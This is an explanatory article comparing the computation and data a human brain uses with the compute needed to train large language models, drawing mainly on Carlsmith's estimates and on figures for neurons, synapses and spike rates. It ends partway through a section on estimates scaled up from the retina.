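# How much computation and data a human brain uses to learn, compared with training a large neural network

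## The brain and a neural network in comparable units

The human brain and a large artificial neural network both learn by changing the strengths of a vast number of connections. Engineers can calculate fairly closely how much arithmetic and data go into training a network. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for the brain, and rough estimates differ by factors of thousands. People have been making such estimates since at least 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann gave one in bits per second. Most now use the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A count of FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures its speed.

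The comparison is useful because the brain is the only known system with the full range of human abilities, so the amount of computation it uses must be enough to produce them. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, likened the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example is a steel one. Working out how many bricks would do the steel's job gives a sufficient number, but not the minimum. Carlsmith also stresses that even with a fast enough computer, the right software may be very hard to create.

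### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron receives signals through branching dendrites, combines them in its cell body, and sends its own signal out along a fibre called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) different inside and outside the cell, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. There it can trigger the release of chemicals into a narrow gap. The chemicals open channels on the receiving neuron and shift its voltage.

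The strength of a synapse determines how far, and in which direction, one spike shifts the next neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise that strength as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with past activity on both sides of the synapse, and those changes are a large part of how a brain learns. Neurons also grow and lose synapses, alter how readily they fire, and respond to chemicals that act on whole groups of cells at once. How much of this matters for computation is an open question. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

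The standard count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. From that sample, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95% confidence range of 73 to 99 billion for the average. The only other such study Goriely found applied the same method to five elderly women and gave 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did that second study, still defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The difference matters little for a comparison with computers, since the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of only 1.6. The neurons' location matters more, since only about 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

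Synapses are harder to count, and most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Figures for the cortex provide a rough check. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) used a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a cortical volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres, which gives 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex that contained about 150 million connections, as Scientific American reported in *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*. At that density, the whole cortex would have only 7 × 10^13. This lower figure is not conclusive, because the fragment came from a single patient, whose surgeons removed it to reach the source of epileptic seizures. Still, both totals are closer to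 the bottom of the usual range than the top.

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second but rarely do. Recordings mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and electrodes may be biased towards the most active cells. Lennie instead estimated the average rate from the cortex's energy use. One spike in a human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on. Lennie took the cortex's measured energy use, subtracted what the tissue uses for everything except spikes, and divided the remainder by the energy per spike and the number of neurons, which gave 0.16 spikes per second. Choosing generous values for all the uncertain inputs raised the result only to 0.94, and on the best estimates an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith gave this argument the most weight and adopted a range of 0.1 to 1, although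 the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. Lennie's estimate covers only the cortex, so applying it to the other four fifths of the brain's neurons is partly a guess.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts according to Wang's *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (2026), or 15 to 25 watts according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. It accounts for a fifth of an adult's energy use and closer to half of a child's. Very little of this energy goes to computation. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* attributes 0.1 watt to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to sending signals over long distances.

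### How a network computes and learns

The artificial neuron began as a model of the biological one. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices can perform simple logical calculations (*AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). Artificial neurons today use graded values instead. Each one multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, which are the numbers set by training.

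A language model reads text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, as Agoston explains in *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (2024), so the first predictions are worthless. Training then repeats one cycle. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the training program computes an error, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the tokens that actually came next. In the backward pass, the program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and running the model needs only forward passes.

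### Counting the work of training

The total FLOP spent on this process, the training compute, follows a simple rule that goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An appendix to *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open model for writing code, explains why training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each weight is multiplied by an input and the product is added to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass computes how the error depends on the weight, so that training can adjust it. This takes two more operations, multiplying the unit's error signal by the input and adding the product to a total for the batch. The backward pass also computes how the error depends on the input, because the input came from an earlier layer whose weights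 need adjusting too. This takes another two, multiplying the error signal by the weight and adding the product to a sum. The forward pass therefore takes 2 operations per parameter per token and the backward pass 4. Updating the parameters also takes some computation, but it happens only once per batch, and a batch can hold a million tokens or more.

Meta's open model Llama 3 405B offers a test of the rule. It has 405 billion parameters, and *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) puts its training text at about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta stated in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, since Meta may well have used the same rule to calculate its budget.

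The rule gives somewhat lower figures than the fuller counts in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025). For OLMo 2 32B, trained on 6 trillion tokens, it gives 1.15 × 10^24 rather than 1.30 × 10^24, and for Llama 3 8B it gives 7.2 × 10^23 rather than 9.5 × 10^23. The main omission is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention over 16,384 tokens would add about a twelfth to the compute for a model as wide as Llama 3 405B. Attention can take up most of the compute in narrower models reading longer texts, which is probably why *Scaling with Collapse* lists Qwen2.5-14B at more than five times the rule's figure. Researchers also disagree about whether to count embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling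 Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three conventions on the same training data, and the fitted exponent for how error falls with compute varies between 0.065 and 0.074. These differences cause problems for people who fit such curves, but they are very small compared with the differences between brain estimates, where agreement within a factor of ten is good.

Counting the wrong parameters can cause a larger error. Many recent models are sparse: they replace some of each layer with a set of alternative sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes one from Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and uses 8 per layer for any token. Each token uses 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters. The unused experts do no multiplications in the forward pass and need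 no gradients in the backward pass, so they add nothing to either the 2 or the 4. That is why *UberWeb* (2026), which applies the rule to a list of open models, counts only active parameters for sparse ones. With 36 trillion training tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B comes to 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Qwen3-8B, a dense model from the same family with fewer total parameters, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on the same number of tokens. Using the total parameter count in the rule would overstate the sparse model's training compute ninefold.

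A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory for all its parameters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, because the next token could require any of the experts. The brain's activity is also sparse. Lennie's energy budget allows about 1 in 312 cortical neurons to send a strong signal at any moment, if a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second. So a comparison of storage should use synapses and total parameters, and a comparison of computation should use spikes and active parameters.

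### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

"The brain's computing power" can mean several things, and a figure for one of them is useless as a figure for another.

| Quantity | Unit | In a brain | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | FLOP/s | Rate of computing that would match its abilities | Rate needed to run a trained model |
| Information stored | Bits | What its synapses hold | Total parameters × bits per parameter |
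| Operations over a lifetime | FLOP | FLOP/s × seconds lived | Training compute |
| Data taken in | Words, tokens or bits | Everything a person hears, reads and senses | Training tokens |
| Operations over evolution | FLOP | Work of all the nervous systems that led to ours | No exact match; perhaps the search for good designs |

None of these pairs fits exactly. A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so its FLOP/s figure is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same tasks. A model's FLOP/s depends on how fast its operator runs it. Llama 3 405B takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token (2 for each parameter), and its operator can produce one token a second or a hundred. A computer doing the brain's tasks would also need enough memory. Carlsmith cites Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't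 have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Multiplying a network's parameter count by the bits per parameter gives its storage capacity. At 16 bits each, Llama 3 405B's parameters occupy 6.5 × 10^12 bits, but this figure doesn't show how much of that space holds anything the model has learned, or whether a synapse corresponds to a parameter.

A brain's lifetime compute is its rate in FLOP per second multiplied by the number of seconds it has lived, which is about 10^9 for a thirty-year-old. People often compare the brain's rate directly with a model's training compute, which leaves out this factor. Carlsmith illustrates the gap between running and training a model with the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. Comparing lifetime compute with training compute is still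 inexact, because training compute only sets a model's parameters, while a brain uses the same spikes to learn and to act. A lifetime total therefore counts all the computation for walking, looking and sleeping as learning.

The comparison of data depends heavily on what is counted. People seem to learn from far less data than a model trained on 36 trillion tokens if we count words, but their advantage looks much smaller if we count raw signals from the eyes. A child also chooses where to look and sees what happens when she drops a cup, while a language model in training gets text that people wrote and collected.

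The comparison includes an evolutionary total because no child starts from random weights. The genome supplies an innate prior (structure or bias that a learner has before any experience), which natural selection produced over hundreds of millions of years. One candidate for the AI equivalent is researchers' search for network designs and training methods, including failed runs. Part of training arguably counts too, since a network has to learn from data some of what an infant is born with. But evolution selected genomes, and a human genome holds roughly 6 × 10^9 bits, far too few to list the strengths of 10^14 synapses.

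## Operations per second: counting neurons and synapses

### What it means to match a brain

A computer could match a brain by copying its physical processes down to some chosen level of detail. It could also copy only the signals that neurons send one another, ignoring the processes inside the cells that produce them, or perform the same tasks by any method. These goals require very different amounts of computation, and published estimates often differ because they are based on different goals.

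Old games consoles show how much the computation needed to imitate a machine depends on how closely it is copied. The 1990 Super Nintendo's processor ran at about 3 megahertz. During the 1990s people played its games on 25-megahertz PCs using emulators, programs that carry out a chip's instructions on another machine. Those emulators got small things wrong, and some games needed patches. Ars Technica reported in 2011 that an emulator that reproduced the console's behaviour exactly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, about a thousand times the console's clock speed. Simulating the electronics takes even more computation. A program that simulates early arcade games transistor by transistor couldn't run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC of 2011, and that extra detail adds nothing for someone who only wants to play the game.

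Arithmetic by hand shows the opposite problem. A standard floating-point number carries about seven decimal digits, so multiplying two of them on paper takes 49 single-digit products and then a long addition. Someone who finishes in two minutes manages less than 0.01 FLOP/s, which by that measure makes a brain far less powerful than a pocket calculator. But the person's neurons are active the whole time. On a middling estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a computer reproducing their signals for those two minutes would do about 10^17 FLOP to complete one multiplication.

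So "performing the same tasks" is vague unless the tasks are specified. Carlsmith includes any cognitive task that a human brain can do, such as writing code to solve a complex problem within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. Only inputs and outputs count, so whether the computer would be conscious doesn't matter.

It is hard to know how much physical detail a copy of the brain's processes would need. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2008 Future of Humanity Institute report that this depends on scale separation, which means that small-scale details hardly affect large-scale behaviour. Their report was about whole brain emulation, or scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves like the original. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, but they can't ignore the small scale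 in a turbulent fluid, where small disturbances grow into large ones. A computer has a clear separation between its electric currents and its logic, but nobody knows whether the brain has a similar one, or at what scale.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of stopping at various levels. The figures that Carlsmith quotes from them span 28 orders of magnitude:

| What the computer copies | FLOP/s |
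|---|---|
| Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These numbers are very rough. Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the list. That method would multiply 10^15 modelled parts by 10 FLOP and 1,000 time steps per second, giving 10^19 FLOP per second. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would need about 4 × 10^29, which is about 25 trillion times lower than the figure in the bottom row.

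The report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In an informal poll there, most participants seemed to think that the right level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in operations per second. People at a brain emulation workshop are also unlikely to be typical neuroscientists. One participant, Randal Koene, said in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), that the report dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and skipped system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown component turns its inputs into outputs. That omission is serious because nobody can tell which details a model may leave out without solving this problem.

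Even a perfect simulation of the brain would show only how much computation is enough to match it. If a simulation running at 10^18 FLOP/s did everything a person can do, some other program might do the same at 10^12. To show that 10^18 is required, someone would have to rule out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. This is why Carlsmith estimates how much computation is enough, and regards "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" as too vague to estimate. The phrase could mean the least computation needed by any program, by one that works in a brain-like way, or by one that engineers could actually find by training. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, expected the gap between "enough" and "required" to be small for at least some tasks, where the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right,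 estimates based on the brain are better evidence about the minimum than they seem.

### Carlsmith's count

Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to copy the signals between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals which that neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The total comes from a short formula:

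FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse) + firing decisions + learning

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and its neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Lennie's figures for the cortex alone, 3.3 × 10^14 synapses and 0.16 spikes per second, give 5 × 10^13.

The next step is to decide how many operations to count for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The simplest answer is one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. An artificial network would also multiply the weight by the input, but a spike either happens or doesn't, so the input is always 1 or 0 and no multiplication is needed. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the addition, since noise in the cell blurs any finer differences.

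At a real synapse, a spike often fails to release any chemical. The chance of release ranges from under 10% at some synapses to over 90% at others. Christiano thought a computer could imitate this with little computation by drawing a random number. The effect of a spike also builds up and fades as channels open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to follow that response over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for unidentified complications.

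Each neuron also has to "decide" whether to fire. Since a neuron has thousands of synapses, one might expect this to cost almost nothing by comparison. But a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, perhaps once every few seconds, while most neuron models recalculate the cell's state a thousand or more times per second. This roughly cancels the difference in numbers. The cost then depends on the model:

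| Model of the firing decision | FLOP and time step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 per 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for ion channels | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how ion channels produce a spike, include more detail than the brain's tasks require. The simpler Izhikevich model reproduces many of the same firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computation. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations may also not need to be recalculated so often. Sarpeshkar counted 1,200 FLOP for a firing decision, but only when the neuron spikes. At one spike per second, this lowers the Hodgkin–Huxley total from 10^17 to about 10^14 FLOP per second.

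The computation used for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. New connections grow too rarely to matter much. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (the small knobs on which many synapses sit) appeared or disappeared in two weeks. Synapses change strength more often. Under a Hebbian rule, which adjusts a synapse according to activity on both sides of it, each update might take 3 to 5 FLOP. If the brain learned as artificial networks do, by calculating how each weight affects an error, experts whom Carlsmith consulted said learning would roughly double the computation. Using the count of 2 and 4 operations for language models, it would triple. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. It might take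 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. Carlsmith settled on 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse for learning, the same as for signalling, and called this one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate.

In the table below, the low and high columns use the ends of these ranges, and the middle column uses a value roughly halfway between them in orders of magnitude.

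| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Signals at synapses (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 9 × 10^14 | 10^17 |
| Firing decisions (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Learning (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 9 × 10^14 | 10^17 |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 |

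Carlsmith rounds to whole orders of magnitude and gives the range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. For signals at synapses, half of that spread comes from uncertainty about the synapse count and firing rate, which better measurements could reduce. The other half comes from uncertainty about the FLOP per spike, which counting synapses and spikes can't settle. The values in the high column may also be impossible in combination, since a real brain with that many synapses might not have the energy to fire that often.

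Many older estimates use only the first part of the formula. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16. Replacing the 200 with a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives 10^13 to 10^14. Carlsmith found several such estimates between 10^12 and 10^17, which differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Their agreement is little reassurance, because they all treat a spike at a synapse as the basic unit of computation and would all be wrong if it isn't.

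Carlsmith also considered other methods, including limits set by the brain's energy supply. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would let a computer with the right software match a person's performance, which still allows for nearly even odds that 10^15 is too little. He put the probability that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. For comparison, one V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, does up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku does about 4 × 10^17. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warned that the experts he spoke to were probably more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists in general.

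### Reasons to go higher

The count includes no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must still be multiplied by the FLOP per update. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that in current simulations a digital neuron and its synapses usually need 1 to 10 million operations per second, or roughly 10^17 to 10^18 for 86 billion neurons. Researchers have tested a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 120 times slower than real time, although the bottleneck was the connections between chips, not the arithmetic. These figures describe how much computation modellers use at present. They would be evidence of what a brain requires only if models that use less computation had failed at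 the same tasks.

Spike timing could further increase the computation required, because a model that must get the timing exactly right needs very short time steps. Some circuits do use precise timing. Barn owls locate sounds with neurons that are accurate to a millisecond or better. Some simulated networks also need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce the way their neurons synchronise. But precise timing may be an unreliable way to run a whole brain. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered one spike out of millions in a large simulation, the firing of the entire network reorganised within half a second. Real brains keep working even though the timing of their spikes varies randomly. Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain, but not everywhere, only the number of spikes over a short period matters.

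Dendrites pose a more serious problem for the count. They have voltage-sensitive channels and can produce local spikes, but the count treats them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. One team recorded from the dendrites of live rats and found spikes there five to ten times as often as in the cell body. If each dendritic branch does its own processing, a neuron is more like a small network than a single unit.

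Dario Amodei, another technical adviser on Carlsmith's project, argued that the shape of the cell limits how much computation in the dendrites can add. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per non-linear function, a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and passes the total through one such function uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which sums 100 of them and applies its own function before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, and even one function per input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

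Carlsmith found a gap in this argument, which compares the two neurons when all 1,000 inputs need adding at every step. At one spike per second, only about one input is active each millisecond, so the additions take very little computation. If the computer still has to evaluate 100 branch functions every millisecond, the total computation rises about a hundredfold. The argument works well only if a model can also skip inactive branches.

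The best-known attempt to measure a neuron's complexity is by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They used a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex. They fed random spikes into its 1,278 synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input. In the 2020 preprint that Carlsmith examined, a good match required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. That network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage and scored 0.991 out of 1 on a measure of spike prediction. The version published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers.

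The team then removed NMDA receptors, a type of channel that stays open for a relatively long time and responds to the local voltage. After that, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. So most of the difficulty came from one known mechanism rather than from the cell's biological detail in general.

The first layer of the seven-layer network processes 35 milliseconds of input at a time, so it takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications for each millisecond of activity. The other six layers together take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128. The total is about 9 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, or around 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. Carlsmith multiplies this by 10^11 neurons to get 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, 20,000 times the top of his range.

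That total is probably too high. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons reduces it to 3 × 10^20, even if every one of them is as complex as this large cell. The researchers said that a smaller network might work, so their figure is an upper limit on the complexity of the cell they modelled. They also required the network to predict the cell's response to random inputs very precisely, which may have little to do with what the cell does in a working brain. In an earlier study with a less demanding target, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal cell's response, compared with 82% for a single layer.

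The main objection is that the comparison runs in only one direction. Beniaguev and colleagues measured how large an artificial network must be to imitate a neuron, but not how many neurons it would take to imitate that network. A single artificial unit can add a thousand numbers with seven-digit precision. It might take a great many noisy neurons to do the same, but that wouldn't make the unit more powerful than a piece of brain. Carlsmith similarly points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does.

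Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a test that would answer this. Networks of this size can recognise handwritten digits, so someone could try to teach a single living cortical neuron to do the same. Carlsmith says success would be very strong evidence for high estimates, but Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total in 2015 by a different method. Dettmers compared each neuron to a convolutional network, then the dominant type in image recognition, which slides small grids of weights called filters across its input. Dendritic branches set the size of the filters, with five time steps to cover the fraction of a second in which a person recognises an object. Dettmers gave granule cells, the tiny and very common neurons of the cerebellum at the back of the brain, a filter of 3 × 4 × 5, and Purkinje cells,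 which are among the cerebellum's largest neurons, a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5. The total for the brain was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which Dettmers called a lower bound because it left out learning, gene regulation, glia and much else.

Dettmers's estimate is the amount of computation one particular model needs, not a lower bound on what a computer would need. He acknowledged that approximately solving the equations for the flow of charge would take much less computation and still be accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He preferred convolution because a network built from it can learn, which may be a sensible choice for comparing brains with deep learning. Almost all of the total comes from the cerebellum, although Dettmers wrote that the cerebrum carries out almost all of the important functions. Some of the biology is also doubtful. He put the firing rate of most neurons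 at 50 to 1,000 times per second, at least 300 times Lennie's estimate for the cortex.

Other kinds of signalling seem less likely to change the estimate, even where they matter to behaviour. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding tissue and affect whole groups of cells. But it can take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them, and their effects are slow. Because these signals are rare, slow and shared by many cells, they add little computation to an estimate that already includes at least 10^13 spikes at synapses every second. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes keep track of failed attempts to move and eventually make the fish give up. Some astrocytes respond to nearby neurons in about a tenth of a second, but many of their signals take seconds. Carlsmith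 concluded that these mechanisms probably don't raise the total by much, and said that most experts with a view seemed to agree.

Slow chemistry is harder to dismiss in learning, because a process that takes several seconds can't affect how someone catches a ball but can affect whether they catch the next one. Suppose that each synapse contains ten interacting chemical quantities, and that a model has to update each of them 100 times per second. Even at one FLOP per update, that is 1,000 FLOP per second at each synapse, or 10^17 for 10^14 synapses. The ten quantities and the 100 updates per second don't come from measurements, but neither is absurd, and together they put the estimate at the top of Carlsmith's range even with the low-end synapse count.

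### Reasons to go lower

The same method would badly overestimate the power of an ordinary computer. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, lists this among the reasons that the brain's true figure could be below 10^13 FLOP/s. An engineer who wanted to match a pocket calculator without knowing what it was for could simulate its chip, tracking the changing voltages of thousands of transistors and wires. But a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. Nearly all of the transistors' complicated physics is irrelevant to the answer, which depends only on whether each one is on or off.

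Much of a neuron's complexity may be irrelevant in the same way. Cells have to stay alive, keep their voltages steady and send pulses along leaky fibres, and a computer doesn't have to do any of this. Even the complexity of dendrites might reduce to a simple computation. On one theory of pyramidal cells, several neighbouring synapses have to be active together to set off a spike in a dendrite, and a spike in any one dendrite prepares the cell to fire. These are AND operations joined by ORs, which would take less than one FLOP per incoming spike. At 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second, signalling for the whole brain would then take less than 10^14 FLOP/s. Someone who understood what groups of neurons do could perhaps replace each group with a few lines of code and save far more computation.

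A real example is a locust neuron that helps the insect jump out of the way of approaching objects. Researchers think the electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A detailed model of the cell would need a huge number of operations to reproduce these, while a computer could do the arithmetic directly. Another example is a circuit of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters that produces the rhythm of the stomach muscles. In simulations of more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost the same rhythm, so a model clearly doesn't need to copy every detail. But Eve Marder, who has spent much of her career studying the circuit, told Carlsmith that some of the detail helps the animal change smoothly from one rhythm to another, and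 that most models can't reproduce this.

Overall, Carlsmith found the case for numbers below his range more convincing than the case for numbers above it, though he noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required. The transistor argument has a weakness. An engineer can ignore a transistor's physics because people designed the chip and know what it computes, but nobody knows this for most of the brain. That knowledge may be hard to get. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods failed to reveal how the chip processes information. Any saving that depends on understanding the brain's algorithm is therefore still theoretical, and nobody can say whether it is a factor of ten or ten thousand.

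Some simulations of whole small brains are now good enough to offer a more direct test. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues combined the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain with more than 127,000 simple model neurons. Schons reports that they successfully checked the model against the circuits real flies use for feeding and grooming. This suggests that for some behaviours the wiring matters much more than what happens inside each cell. Even recent simulations of the 302-neuron worm, however, produce only a limited range of behaviour, which is often inaccurate. Any laptop has enough FLOP/s to run such a small network, so the limit is knowledge of the neurons rather than computing power.

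## Operations per second: estimates from function, energy and communication

Instead of counting synapses and spikes, researchers can estimate the brain's FLOP/s from the computation a machine needs to do the same job as a piece of the brain, from the brain's energy supply, or from the amount of information brain cells pass to one another.

### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. Each fibre reports on a small patch of the image, mainly signalling edges and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, noted that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one such patch. The retina gets through roughly ten images per second,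 so a computer doing its job would need:

100 instructions × 10^6 patches × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times the size of the retina and scaled up his estimate for the retina to get 10^14 instructions per second, or about 10^14 FLOP/s if one instruction counts as one FLOP. That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

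The factor of 100,000 is uncertain. Moravec described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would make the brain at least 30,000 times larger by volume. Rahul Sarpeshkar's figures for the retina, 2,500 square millimetres by 0.16 millimetres, make the brain only about 4,000 times larger. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He later argued for volume and mass because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Nobody has shown that computation is proportional to volume or to the number of neurons.

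The figure for the retina itself may be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to huge changes in brightness. Carlsmith therefore also looked at neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres leave the eye. One, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), predicts how a salamander's ganglion cells respond to natural images. Its predictions correlate with the real responses at more than 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability.

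This network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of activity. Most of that goes into processing the image, which the network does once for all the cells it covers, so the computation per cell falls as the number of cells rises. With about ten cells, as in a typical experiment, it is 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. With 2,500 cells, it would be about 10^7. Carlsmith chose the second figure, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells, while the first would give 2 × 10^15. Another network, which Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells, would need about 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina.

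Carlsmith then scaled up all three retina estimates in several ways:

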